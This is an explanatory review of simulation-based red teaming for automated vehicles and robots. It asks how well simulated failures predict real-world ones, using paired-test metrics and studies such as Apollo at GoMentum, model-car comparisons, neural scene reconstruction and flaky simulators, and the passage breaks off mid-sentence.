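# Do dangerous behaviors found in simulation predict how fielded systems behave?

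## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Simulation testing means running an automated car, a robot or a software agent in a computed substitute for its surroundings to see how it behaves. The simulator is the program that computes what the system senses and what effects its actions have. Developers use simulators for red teaming, a deliberate search for conditions under which a system behaves dangerously. A search program might vary the speed of a simulated cyclist thousands of times until the car hits the cyclist, or vary the position of a glass on a table until the robot's gripper breaks it. Nobody gets hurt in these tests, many can run in parallel, and engineers can repeat a rare situation whenever they like.

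Real driving can't easily replace simulation testing. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, reports that a developer would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of testing to show with statistical confidence that an automated car has a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A change to the software can then require new evidence.

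A fielded system is the real system in ordinary use, not in a laboratory or on a test track. A danger found in simulation may also exist in the fielded system, or it may be a simulator artifact, a result caused by an error or simplification in the simulator rather than a fault in the car or robot. Engineers can spend weeks trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist because of an artifact. Missing a real danger can be far worse. If conditions are easier in simulation than in the real world, a system can pass every test and then hurt someone.

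### What a simulator computes

A simulator advances in short steps, perhaps fifty per simulated second. Each step starts from a state, which includes where everything is, how fast it is moving, and how slippery the road is. From that state the simulator computes sensor data, such as a camera image or the cloud of distance points that a lidar (a laser range-finder) would return. The system under test receives the data, and its policy, the learned program that turns a robot's or vehicle's sensor data into actions, chooses an action such as braking, steering, or closing the robot's fingers. The simulator then computes the next state from the current state and the action, and the process repeats.

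*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) describes the loop with two functions. An observation model $O(z_t \mid s_t)$ gives the sensor data $z_t$ for a state $s_t$. A transition model $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the next state $s_{t+1}$ after the system takes action $a_t$. The real world has its own versions of both, which nobody can write down exactly, and a simulator approximates them. Errors in the simulated sensing, motion or surroundings can make a system behave differently in the simulator than in the world, and this difference is called the reality gap.

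Errors can compound because each action changes what the system senses next. A car that brakes a little late sees the next image from a slightly different place, which may change its next action too. Engineers call testing that includes this feedback closed-loop testing. Replaying a recorded drive is a weaker test, since the recording stays the same whatever the software does. Chakra (2022), in *Exiting the Simulation*, describes driving software as a chain of sensing, planning and acting, and warns that small errors in sensing can become catastrophic ones in planning and control.

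The same loop describes a language-model agent working on a computer. The state is the contents of a mailbox or file system, the sensor data are the text the agent reads, and the action is a command.

### Where the error enters

Simulated sensor data is too clean. Aljalbout and colleagues list simulated cameras that leave out lens flare and rolling-shutter distortion, and simulated lidar that poorly reproduces how different materials reflect a beam at different angles. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size, but real noise varies with temperature, lighting, surface and motion, and an error in one frame tends to carry over into the next.

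Simulated motion has similar shortcuts. Most robot simulators treat bodies as rigid and assume motors deliver the commanded force instantly. Real arms flex, gears have play, and a drained battery reduces the force a motor can produce. Contact is even harder to simulate, because materials deform under pressure and friction changes as surfaces begin to slide, so a grasp that holds in the simulator may slip on a real robot. Even correct equations need accurate values for mass and friction, and the computer has to approximate continuous motion in discrete steps.

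People and traffic may be the crudest part of a simulation. Simulated humans usually follow preset paths with a few simple reactions. A simulated driver who never slows down for a merging car will cause collisions that a real driver would have prevented, and one who always yields will prevent collisions that would happen with real drivers.

Timing also differs. Messages inside a real machine arrive late or get lost, and control loops run at different rates than in the simulator. Some of the delay comes from the machine's own computer. An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that driving models may behave differently after engineers convert and compress them to run on the vehicle.

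In an invented example, a simulated car travels at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and, once the brakes engage, loses 7 metres per second every second. It needs 14² ÷ (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop, so it stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian standing 16 metres ahead. If the real car has 0.2 seconds more delay between camera and brake, it travels another 2.8 metres before slowing and hits the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. If the pedestrian were 30 metres away, both cars would stop in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the general point that a tiny timing error can change a test result near a braking threshold, while a visible improvement in image quality may not change the car's behavior at all.

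So a simulator can be realistic enough for one use but not for another. The engineers whom Song and colleagues interviewed judged fidelity by purpose, and would accept a simulator for testing route planning that they would reject for testing vision. Armed forces formalize that judgment as accreditation, an official decision that a simulator is good enough for one stated use. Errors also do more damage when a learning system or search program can find them, because it may hit on a simulator exploit, a behavior that gains reward or success by using an artifact.

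### From software to ordinary use

Between a pure simulation and the street lie several kinds of test that mix real and computed parts.

| Test | What is real | What is simulated or staged |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The system's software | Vehicle motion, sensor data, road, traffic |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and some hardware, such as the vehicle's computer | Usually the vehicle's motion and its surroundings |
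| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A moving vehicle | Sensor data and the traffic in them |
| Mixed-reality test | A moving vehicle and most of its sensor data | Virtual objects inserted into those data |
| Closed track | Vehicle, sensors, road surface, weather | Staged encounters, often with dummies for people |
| Ordinary use | Everything | Nothing |

The middle rows, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed reality, are the least obvious. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a small model car for both. In vehicle-in-the-loop runs, cameras around the room track the car and send its position to the simulator. The simulator generates what the car's sensors would detect from that position, the driving software reacts to this simulated data, and the physical car carries out the command. The car therefore physically moves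 but receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the simulator draws only the virtual obstacle and overlays it on the live camera image. For distance data, the set-up keeps the nearer of the real and virtual readings at each point, so a virtual box can hide a real wall behind it.

Researchers use these labels in different ways, and a label alone does not show which parts of a test were real. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) adds a "scenario-in-the-loop" test, which brings physical props such as pedestrian dummies into a partly virtual scene. In the model-car experiment, the driving software ran on a workstation in every mode, including the fully physical one, so none of the comparisons included any delay an on-board computer might add. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues addresses this problem by recording six components separately: the road and weather,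 the other road users, sensing, the estimate of the vehicle's own position, the vehicle's motion, and the computer with its driving software.

### Four outcomes and two rates

The clearest evidence comes from a paired test, which runs the same cases in a simulator and on the real system and compares the outcomes case by case. Matching average failure rates don't show that the simulator predicts which cases will fail. For example, a car could fail 10 of 100 cases in simulation and 10 of the same 100 on the track without failing any case in both.

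Each pair has one of four outcomes. The numbers in this table come from an invented set of 100 tests.

| | Real system fails | Real system passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | Recurrence: 12 | False alarm: 8 |
| **Passes in simulation** | Miss: 4 | Correct pass: 76 |

The recurrence rate is the share of simulated failures that recur on the real system, which here is 12 ÷ (12 + 8), or 60%. The miss rate is the share of simulated passes that fail on the real system, which here is 4 ÷ (4 + 76), or 5%. A developer who tests only the 20 simulated failures on the track can measure the recurrence rate but not the miss rate. Measuring the miss rate requires real tests of cases that passed in simulation, and those tests are tedious and easy to cut from a budget.

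Overall agreement makes a simulator look better than it is. Here the two verdicts match in 88 of 100 cases, but a useless simulator that passed every case would match in 84. The 5% miss rate can also mislead. It is small because most cases are safe, yet the simulator missed 4 of the 16 real failures, or a quarter.

A recurrence rate also depends on the mix of tests, not just on the simulator. In the example, the simulator catches 75% of real failures and raises a false alarm on about 9.5% of safe cases. If those two percentages held for 1,000 routine cases that also contained 16 real failures, the simulator would again catch 12 but would raise about 94 false alarms, and the recurrence rate would drop from 60% to about 11%. This is one reason to support the request by Lambertenghi and colleagues for benchmarks that publish all four counts and keep routine cases separate from borderline ones.

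Small samples add further uncertainty. With 12 recurrences in 20 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is roughly 39% to 78%.

A study also needs a rule for deciding whether a failure recurred, because some simulators give different results when engineers repeat an identical run, and real machines vary too. If a real car hits the dummy in three runs out of ten, the failure recurred under the rule "at least once" but not under the rule "in most runs". If engineers run the test only once in simulation and once in reality, the results may differ because of this variation rather than the reality gap.

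### Three questions under one name

People who ask whether simulation "predicts" reality may mean any of three things, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on another.

The recurrence rate measures how often the exact failure found in simulation happens again with the real system. For example, if a simulated car hits a cyclist who rides out from behind a parked van at 4 metres per second, testers stage the same encounter with the real car and a dummy, and see whether the car hits it. This is a demanding test because a difference of a few centimetres or a tenth of a second may decide the result.

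Testers can also check whether the same kind of failure recurs. The real car might stop for a cyclist who appears exactly as in the simulation but hit another who appears half a second later. A test for the exact failure would count the simulated collision as a false alarm, although the simulator had exposed a real weakness, the late detection of cyclists behind vans. Testers need a range of real cases similar to the simulated one, and they need to define "the same kind" in advance. If any collision counts, almost every simulated collision will seem to recur eventually.

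Does the simulator rank systems correctly? Suppose version A of a driving program fails 20% of simulated tests and version B fails 10%, while on the real car the figures are 4% and 2%. The simulator exaggerates the failure rate fivefold and still identifies the better version. Roboticists often measure this with the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which Aljalbout and colleagues give as

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

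where $x_i$ is the score of policy $i$ in simulation, $y_i$ its score on the real robot, and the bars mark averages over all the policies. A value near +1 means that policies with better simulated scores tend to have better real ones. Near 0, the simulated score is little guide. The coefficient measures closeness to a straight line, so it can be high across a mixed group of good and bad policies even when the simulator has the best two in the wrong order. And it carries no information about whether any particular crash would happen.

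How often the fielded system will fail is a separate question. The 16 real failures in the invented example do not mean that the car fails 16% of the time on the road, because somebody chose the 100 cases, perhaps for their difficulty. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that scenarios picked to expose failures do not provide a direct estimate of how often such failures occur in operation.

### A test track is not the field

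A closed-track test can use a real car on real tarmac in real rain, but the tester still controls what happens. A dummy pedestrian crosses on cue, a safety driver is ready to take over, and the vehicle has probably been inspected recently. Once machines are fielded, their parts wear, their motors and sensors change with temperature, and they encounter people whose actions nobody has scripted. AustriaTech's *Code of Practice*, a guide for organizations that test automated vehicles, calls for trials on private grounds first, then on public roads, where situations arise that the earlier trials may not include. Even a supervised trial on a public road does not fully reproduce ordinary use.

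Regulators treat these kinds of evidence separately. The global rules on automated driving summarized by UN News (2026) require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible and to monitor and report how vehicles perform after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, lists virtual, track and real-world testing separately from that later monitoring. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses a separate term, "in-service monitoring", for data on how safely a system performs in the field.

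Research papers use "real-world" more loosely. The 2025 model-car paper by Lambertenghi and colleagues applies the term to both closed tracks and public roads, and its own real-world runs took place indoors. In the 2026 review, only 55 of the 235 studies checked their results against a reference with real surroundings, real sensing and real vehicle control. Five of those 55 relied on recordings, and the review counts small-scale cars as real vehicles. Most of the available paired tests can therefore show that a simulated failure recurs on hardware under test conditions, but field records are needed to establish whether it also occurs in ordinary use, where brakes may be worn and other drivers impatient.

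## The same driving test in a simulator and on a real vehicle

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, on a Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California, and in a digital copy of part of the site. To make the copy, they drove around with lidar and cameras, turned the recorded points into a 3D surface that included the road's bumps and cracks, and laid photographs over it. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* reports the outcome of every run, which few researchers have done since for a paired test of a full-size car.

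### A pedestrian who hesitates

In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops partway, and then walks on. Each version is defined by when the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres), and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). A program ran 1,294 simulated tests with values drawn at random from those ranges. A test counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The front bumper is 2.1 metres ahead of the car's centre, so this limit leaves very little room in front. About 2% of the simulated tests were unsafe.

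The team took seven cases to the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2). Three had passed, but tests with similar timings had failed, so the team called them marginal (M1 to M3). The last two (S1 and S2) had passed, and so had tests with similar timings. On the track, a motorized platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The team repeated each case two to five times, for 23 runs in all.

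| Case | Result in simulation | Closest approach in simulation (m) | Closest approach in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Unsafe | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | Unsafe | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | Safe, marginal | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | Safe, marginal | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
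| M3 | Safe, marginal | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | Safe | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | Safe | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The car was unsafe in 5 of the 8 track runs that repeated simulated failures (62.5%), and it hit the dummy in one of them. It was unsafe in 1 of the 15 track runs that repeated simulated passes (6.7%). Both rates are higher when counted by case, since both cases that failed in simulation also failed at least once on the track, as did one of the five that passed in simulation.

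Both rates are imprecise because the samples are small. Even if the eight runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 31% to 86% for the recurrence rate and about 1% to 30% for the miss rate. The eight runs are repeats of two cases, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The one miss was case M3. The simulated car kept 5.85 metres away, the second-largest distance of the seven cases and larger than in S1, which the team considered clearly safe. On the track, the car came within 1.94 metres. The simulated distance didn't indicate a danger, but some tests with similar timings had failed. This suggests that engineers choosing which simulated passes to try on a track would do better to look at the results of similar tests than at a case's own safety margin, though one miss is only weak evidence.

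Repeats of the same case varied a lot. The closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in M2, and from a collision to more than 6 metres in F1. With only one run of F1, the simulated failure could have counted as either a recurrence or a false alarm, depending on chance.

Part of this spread came from the equipment. The platform couldn't start automatically after a set delay, so a person started it by hand when a countdown timer ran out. To separate this timing error from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues worked out the actual timings from recordings of track runs and simulated each of those runs five times. The simulated paths still differed more from the real path than from one another. For example, the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation among the five repeats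 must have come from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs.

### Why the car came too close

The team replayed the track recordings in a tool that displays Apollo's internal state and looked for the cause of each of the six unsafe runs. They attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going ahead. In the fifth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The sixth run ended in a collision and was a perception failure, in which Apollo didn't detect the dummy for at least a second. The car first braked, then inched forward repeatedly until it hit the stationary dummy.

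Simulation should reveal dangers like the planning fault well, because the same planning code runs in the simulator and on the vehicle. Perception is harder to judge because the simulated lidar may return fewer points than a real one, which could make a pedestrian harder to detect in simulation than on the road.

The two unsafe runs of F1 had different causes, one in perception and one in planning. Both count as recurrences of the same simulated failure, although probably at most one had the same fault as the simulated run. The team diagnosed only the track runs, so the 62.5% measures how often a dangerous outcome recurred, not how often the same fault did.

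The team left out a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce those timings. The recurrence rate therefore comes from one cluster of failures, and neither percentage applies directly to all 1,294 tests.

### A model car tested four ways

Repeating a test costs much less with a small car indoors. The 2025 study by Lambertenghi and colleagues used the model car described earlier to compare real driving with three kinds of partly or fully simulated test. A complete driving system drove the car in 126 of the study's 311 test runs, and the other runs measured errors in motion or sensing separately.

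The researchers tested two driving systems. The camera-driven system is a single neural network that turns each camera image into a driving command. It learned from about 50 laps of human driving in one of the two test rooms. The modular system has separate parts for perception, planning and control, which group the points from a distance sensor into obstacles, plan a path around them, and follow it.

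In the easier layout, two obstacles stood on straight stretches where the car had plenty of time to react. In the harder one, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. A third layout was set up in a different room, with a differently coloured floor, narrower lane markings, and a cluttered background that the camera-driven network had never seen. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The table gives failures out of total runs.

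| System and layout | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-driven, easier | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera-driven, harder | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera-driven, unfamiliar room | 3/3 | 0/3 | Not run | 3/3 |
| Modular, easier | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Modular, harder | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | 0/3 | Not run | 0/3 |

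In the harder layout, the camera-driven system produced only false alarms in software-in-the-loop testing. Each time, the simulated car left the lane while steering around an obstacle, less than halfway through the lap. The other two kinds of test show that the simulated images caused these failures, not the simulated motion. All five runs failed again with real motion and simulated images (vehicle-in-the-loop), but none failed when the images were real except for the obstacle (mixed reality).

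The simulated images were poor copies of the real ones. On a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The network still handled the simulated images in the easier layout, and they seem to have caused failures only where the car had little room for error.

In the unfamiliar room, the simulator instead made the network look too safe. The real car left the track in all three runs, a little over a third of the way round, while the simulated car finished every time. The researchers attribute the difference to visual changes in the real room that confused the network and that the simulator didn't reproduce. Because the simulator had made the same network look too dangerous in the other room, its errors would be hard to correct with a single adjustment. But with only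 three runs of each car, a split this extreme would occur about one time in ten even if the real and simulated cars had the same underlying failure rate.

### Finding the cause by removing perception

The more worrying error, in which simulation misses real failures, occurred with the modular system. In the harder layout, the real car failed four of eight runs, with two collisions and two lane departures, while software-in-the-loop simulation showed no failures.

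To find out why, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, both on the real car and in the simulator. The real car then completed all eight runs, and the average difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. If the fault had been in planning or in the car's motion, the real car should have kept failing, so the fault was in perception. The obstacles near the bend came into view late, and the real sensor's data was too imperfect for the system to handle them reliably. The simulated sensor returned clean data, so the problem didn't appear in simulation.

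The drop from four failures in eight runs to none in eight isn't conclusive by itself, because a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in thirteen. The closer match between the paths makes the explanation much more convincing.

The simulated motion was also quite inaccurate. With the same throttle commands, the simulated car went 30% farther than the real one, and its left turns were about 45% too tight. But these errors didn't change any results once the planner had the true obstacle positions, presumably because the controller kept correcting the car's course. An engineer who worked on the simulator's largest errors first might therefore have spent months on the steering model without fixing the miss.

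### The same failure rate in different places

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing of the modular system produced two failures in eight runs, compared with none in the simulator and four on the real car. Neither failure happened in the same place as one on the real car. The collision was with a different obstacle, and the lane departure was on a different part of the track.

Mixed reality matched the real car much more closely. The collisions happened at the same obstacle as on the real car, and the lane departures differed only slightly in time and position. The number of failures was also the same in all six rows of the table. Equal counts alone could be a coincidence, so a paired study should publish where and how each failure occurred.

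Mixed reality may not work as well in other settings. Only the obstacle was virtual in these tests, so the simulator had little to get wrong. The virtual obstacles were also less accurate at a distance. With two obstacles 40 centimetres away, the real and virtual outlines had an overlap of 0.75, where 1 is perfect, but at 160 centimetres the overlap was only 0.29. A full-size car at normal speed has to react to things much farther away than that.

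Mixed reality also needs a real vehicle and enough space to drive it, so it can't replace a search through thousands of simulated tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using it to replay the critical cases that such a search finds. Replaying them would have exposed the camera-driven system's five false alarms, but not the modular system's failures, which occurred in runs that had passed in simulation.

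### More cases on a smaller scale

An earlier study had many more test conditions but ran each one only once. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran 642 laps, half in a simulator and half with a 1:16-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track. The task was just to follow the road. In 285 pairs of laps, the researchers degraded the camera images with effects such as blur, noise and fog. In the other 36, they added an adversarial pattern, a small change to the image designed to push the car's steering to one side.

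With degraded images, the failures were equally severe in 58% of pairs, worse on the real car in 27%, and worse in the simulator in 15%. The severity score depends on how early the car left the road and whether it got back on, so a pair could count as a mismatch even if the car failed in both settings.

The figures on passes and failures are more useful here. Of 86 laps that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the real car, a miss rate of 29%. The study's totals also give an estimate of the recurrence rate. The real car completed 79 laps with degraded images, and 61 of those matched simulated passes. This leaves about 18 real passes among roughly 200 simulated failures, so about nine in ten simulated failures recurred. Much of that high rate comes from the strength of many of the effects. The real car failed 72% of all these laps, so a simulator that failed every lap would have had a 72% recurrence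 rate.

The adversarial patterns produced more false alarms, as 10 of the 32 simulated failures did not recur on the real car. Stocco and colleagues think the natural noise in real images makes these patterns less effective. No attack was more effective on the real car than in the simulator, so simulation looks like a cautious test for this kind of attack, at least on this track.

The researchers trained one version of each network on simulated images for the simulator and another on real images for the car. The two versions had the same design but had learned different things, so the test wasn't strictly paired. This makes all these numbers harder to interpret, because a mismatch could come from the simulator or from the difference between the networks.

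The study offers a promising way to look for failures that simulation misses. The researchers measured a network's uncertainty by repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much the answers varied. Of the laps that passed in simulation, the 42 with above-median uncertainty included 21 of the 25 that failed on the real car. A random selection of 42 would have included about 12.

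### A full-size car in a reconstructed street

If simulated images cause so many of the errors, one remedy is to generate the images from recordings of the real place. Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Cam2Sim* with a full-size Volkswagen Passat. A neural network steered the car at 20 km/h along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich, with three bends and parked cars. From the recordings, they rebuilt the street in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran the same network there with CARLA's ordinary images and with images made by Gaussian splatting. This method represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to photographs, which can be used to redraw the scene from new viewpoints.

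The real car completed all three of its runs. The simulated car failed all three with ordinary CARLA images, after covering less than a quarter of the route, but completed all three with Gaussian splatting.

That paper covers a single weather condition. *Sim-to-Real Autonomous Driving Testing via Scene Reconstruction and Neural Rendering*, Jannussi's master's thesis from the same project, gives results for sun, cloud and snow. The paper's figures match the thesis's cloudy runs. The thesis also tests two other ways of making the images. One is a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns the colour and density of every point in a scene. The other is Stable Diffusion, an image generator guided here by the simulator's layout of the street. The table gives the number of failures in three runs.

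| Source of the images | Sun | Cloud | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real camera, real car | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gaussian splatting | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NeRF | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary CARLA images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Cloudy weather was the easiest condition for the reconstruction methods. In sunshine, NeRF and Stable Diffusion each gave three false alarms. Only Gaussian splatting matched the real car in all three kinds of weather.

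In snow, every method produced the same number of failures as the real car, three, but this match means little. With ordinary CARLA images the car failed all nine runs, so its three failures in snow carry no information about snow. The places where the runs ended are more informative. In real snow, the car got 70% of the way along the street in one run and a little over a third of the way in the other two, and each time it failed by turning too little in a bend. With ordinary CARLA images, the simulated car covered between 13% and 34% of the route, leaving the road twice and hitting a parked car once. With NeRF, it failed every time at 58%, at a spot where the real car never failed.

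With Gaussian splatting, the three runs ended at 70% to 72%. Two failed near the spot where the best real run had failed. The third got past it but ended soon afterwards, because the method couldn't draw the street from positions missing from its training images. The simulator therefore reproduced only the latest of the three real failures and made the system look safer than it was, although every run failed both in the simulator and on the real vehicle. Better images don't reproduce physical conditions such as a slippery road. Jannussi points to the difficulty of reproducing such conditions and warns that a result like this can cause overconfidence.

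Simulated and real paths differed even in the successful runs. In cloudy conditions, the car simulated with Gaussian splatting was outside the range of the real car's paths 67% of the time, usually by about half a metre. That made no difference on this street, but it could matter with a cyclist alongside.

A more basic limit is that the researchers built the images from recordings of the street where they had already tested the real car. The results therefore show that a simulator can reproduce a drive after the fact, which is easier than predicting what will happen on a street where nobody has driven. The reconstruction also contained no moving traffic or pedestrians, so the project can't yet repeat a case like the hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum.

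*DecoupleGS* (2026) compares the output of UniAD, a driving planner, on real and reconstructed images. A measure of the error in UniAD's planned path was 0.76 metres on real images and 0.82 metres on reconstructed ones, while older reconstruction methods gave 0.94 to 1.15 metres. This is good evidence that the images are similar in ways that matter to the planner. But no real car acted on the plans, so this wasn't a paired driving test and can't show whether small differences would have added up to a crash.

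### Few runs, small cars and old software

Paired results on full-size cars are scarce. In their 2026 review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found 132 that directly compared simulated and real results, and 76 that used full-size vehicles. Only 8 of the 235 reported pass and fail rates or how often the automated system gave up control (disengagement). Most of the others measured things like image quality or speed. Outsiders can't easily work out the missing counts because 188 of the studies released no code or data.

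The time and labor needed for track tests explain some of this. At GoMentum, eight people needed half a day to set up the test and another half-day to carry out about 25 runs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of simulated passes would fail on the track, engineers would need to repeat about 300 randomly chosen passes there without a failure. At the GoMentum pace, this would take twelve half-days of driving and cover one pedestrian at one junction.

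Model cars avoid that cost, and they are good for finding causes, since researchers can replace one simulated part at a time with a real one and see whether the failure goes away. They are much less useful for estimating failure rates. The car that Stocco and colleagues used had a top speed of 5 km/h, and the larger model car in the 2025 study doesn't reproduce a full-size vehicle's suspension or weight distribution. The 2026 review warns that physical tests on a scaled platform don't by themselves show that a result applies to full-size cars.

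The driving software in these studies was also old. Fremont and colleagues used Apollo 3.5, from January 2019, because their hardware couldn't run a newer version, and it was already out of date when they published their results. The two model-car studies and the Munich project all used DAVE-2, a network design that Nvidia published in 2016. In Munich it controlled only the steering, and a separate program kept the speed constant. Modern driving systems are far more capable, and may well avoid some of the failures in these studies but have others. According to the 2026 review, even ordinary updates such as retraining the driving software, replacing a sensor model or modifying the vehicle can change which simulator errors matter. Engineers may then need new paired tests for the claims that the change affects.

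## The same driving test in several simulators

Tests on real vehicles are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried checking simulated failures by repeating the test in a second simulator. A simulator built by a different team, with different code for motion and images, probably doesn't contain the same errors as the first. A failure that appears in both simulators is therefore more likely to come from the driving system than a failure that appears in only one, because the driving system is almost the only thing the two tests have in common.

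Suppose that of 100 simulated failures, 50 come from real faults and 50 are artifacts, and that a second simulator reproduces 80% of the real ones but only 10% of the artifacts. Engineers who keep only the reproduced failures are left with 40 real ones and 5 artifacts. This raises the real share from 50% to 89%, but it also discards 10 real failures. The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is low only if the two simulators' errors are independent.

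### A pedestrian warning in two commercial simulators

In an early comparison of this kind, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, 2020) tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to produce dangerous encounters. It generated 400 tests in each simulator, and the researchers then ran each set in the other one. A test counted as unsafe if there was a collision or near miss and PeVi hadn't detected the pedestrian.

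| Search ran in | Unsafe there | Also unsafe in the other simulator | Safe there but unsafe in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 of 400 | 78 of 229 (34%) | 38 of 171 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 of 400 | 212 of 236 (90%) | 0 of 164 |

The simulators would have seemed to agree well to an engineer who started with Pro-SiVIC, but poorly to one who started with PreScan. Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 45 were still near misses or collisions, but PeVi now detected the pedestrian. In the other 106, the encounter was no longer close enough to count as dangerous. PeVi warns but never brakes, so its decisions can't explain those 106. The difference must come from how the simulators model motion or sensing.

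The researchers also looked for conditions that would explain the failures. In PreScan the best predictor was the car's speed, while in Pro-SiVIC it was the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only finding that held in both was that every test with the car at 72 km/h or more was unsafe. The simulators' results therefore matched much better on a broad weakness than on individual failures, and the broad weakness is probably more useful to check on a test track.

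Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and relying mainly on results that hold in more than one. They also recommend guiding the search with measures that depend little on a simulator's internal parts. In their tests, the time to collision, which came from the simulated sensor, differed most between the two simulators, and the distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning zone differed least.

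### Repeating a test in the same simulator

Two simulators can also disagree because one of them gives different results when the same test is repeated. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this by running each test ten times. They used 1,000 tests in four set-ups and 100 in the slowest, which used Transfuser. Most set-ups had several pass-or-fail requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a distance from other cars. The table gives each set-up's result for its flakiest requirement.

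| Simulator | Driving software | Surroundings | Tests with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in autopilot | Small town with traffic | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, a modular system | Small town with traffic | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, a single neural network | Small town with traffic | 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot | Small town with traffic | 74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot | Empty one-lane road | 1% |

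The last two rows use the same simulator and autopilot, so the busier surroundings seem to account for much of the flakiness. Other work fits this pattern. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), which used a test set-up like the one in the last row, reports discarding the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) as finding that about a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky.

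Amini and colleagues had already fixed the random settings they could control. They didn't establish what caused the remaining flakiness, but they suspect small timing differences between the simulator and the driving software, noise the simulators add to camera images, and bugs. They watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the street vanished and the car was no longer on the ground. They argue that engineers should investigate the rest instead of discarding them. But a physically possible failure can still be an artifact of the simulator. In eight of the 40, the car suddenly began turning around on the spot, which the researchers blame on CARLA's own autopilot.

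Because tests are flaky, single runs are as unreliable for comparing two simulators as for comparing a simulator with a real car. They can also miss failures. Pylot broke the rule on distance from other cars in 19 of 1,000 tests when each was run once, but in 66 tests it broke the rule at least once in ten runs.

### Digital siblings

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) combined the results of two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which they called digital siblings. They tested lane-keeping networks, which steer a car along a road from camera images. A search program generated winding roads separately in each simulator, and they then tested each set of roads in the other simulator. They grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpness of the tightest bend, and calculated each simulator's share of failures in each group. They then multiplied the two shares,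 so the result is high only if both are high.

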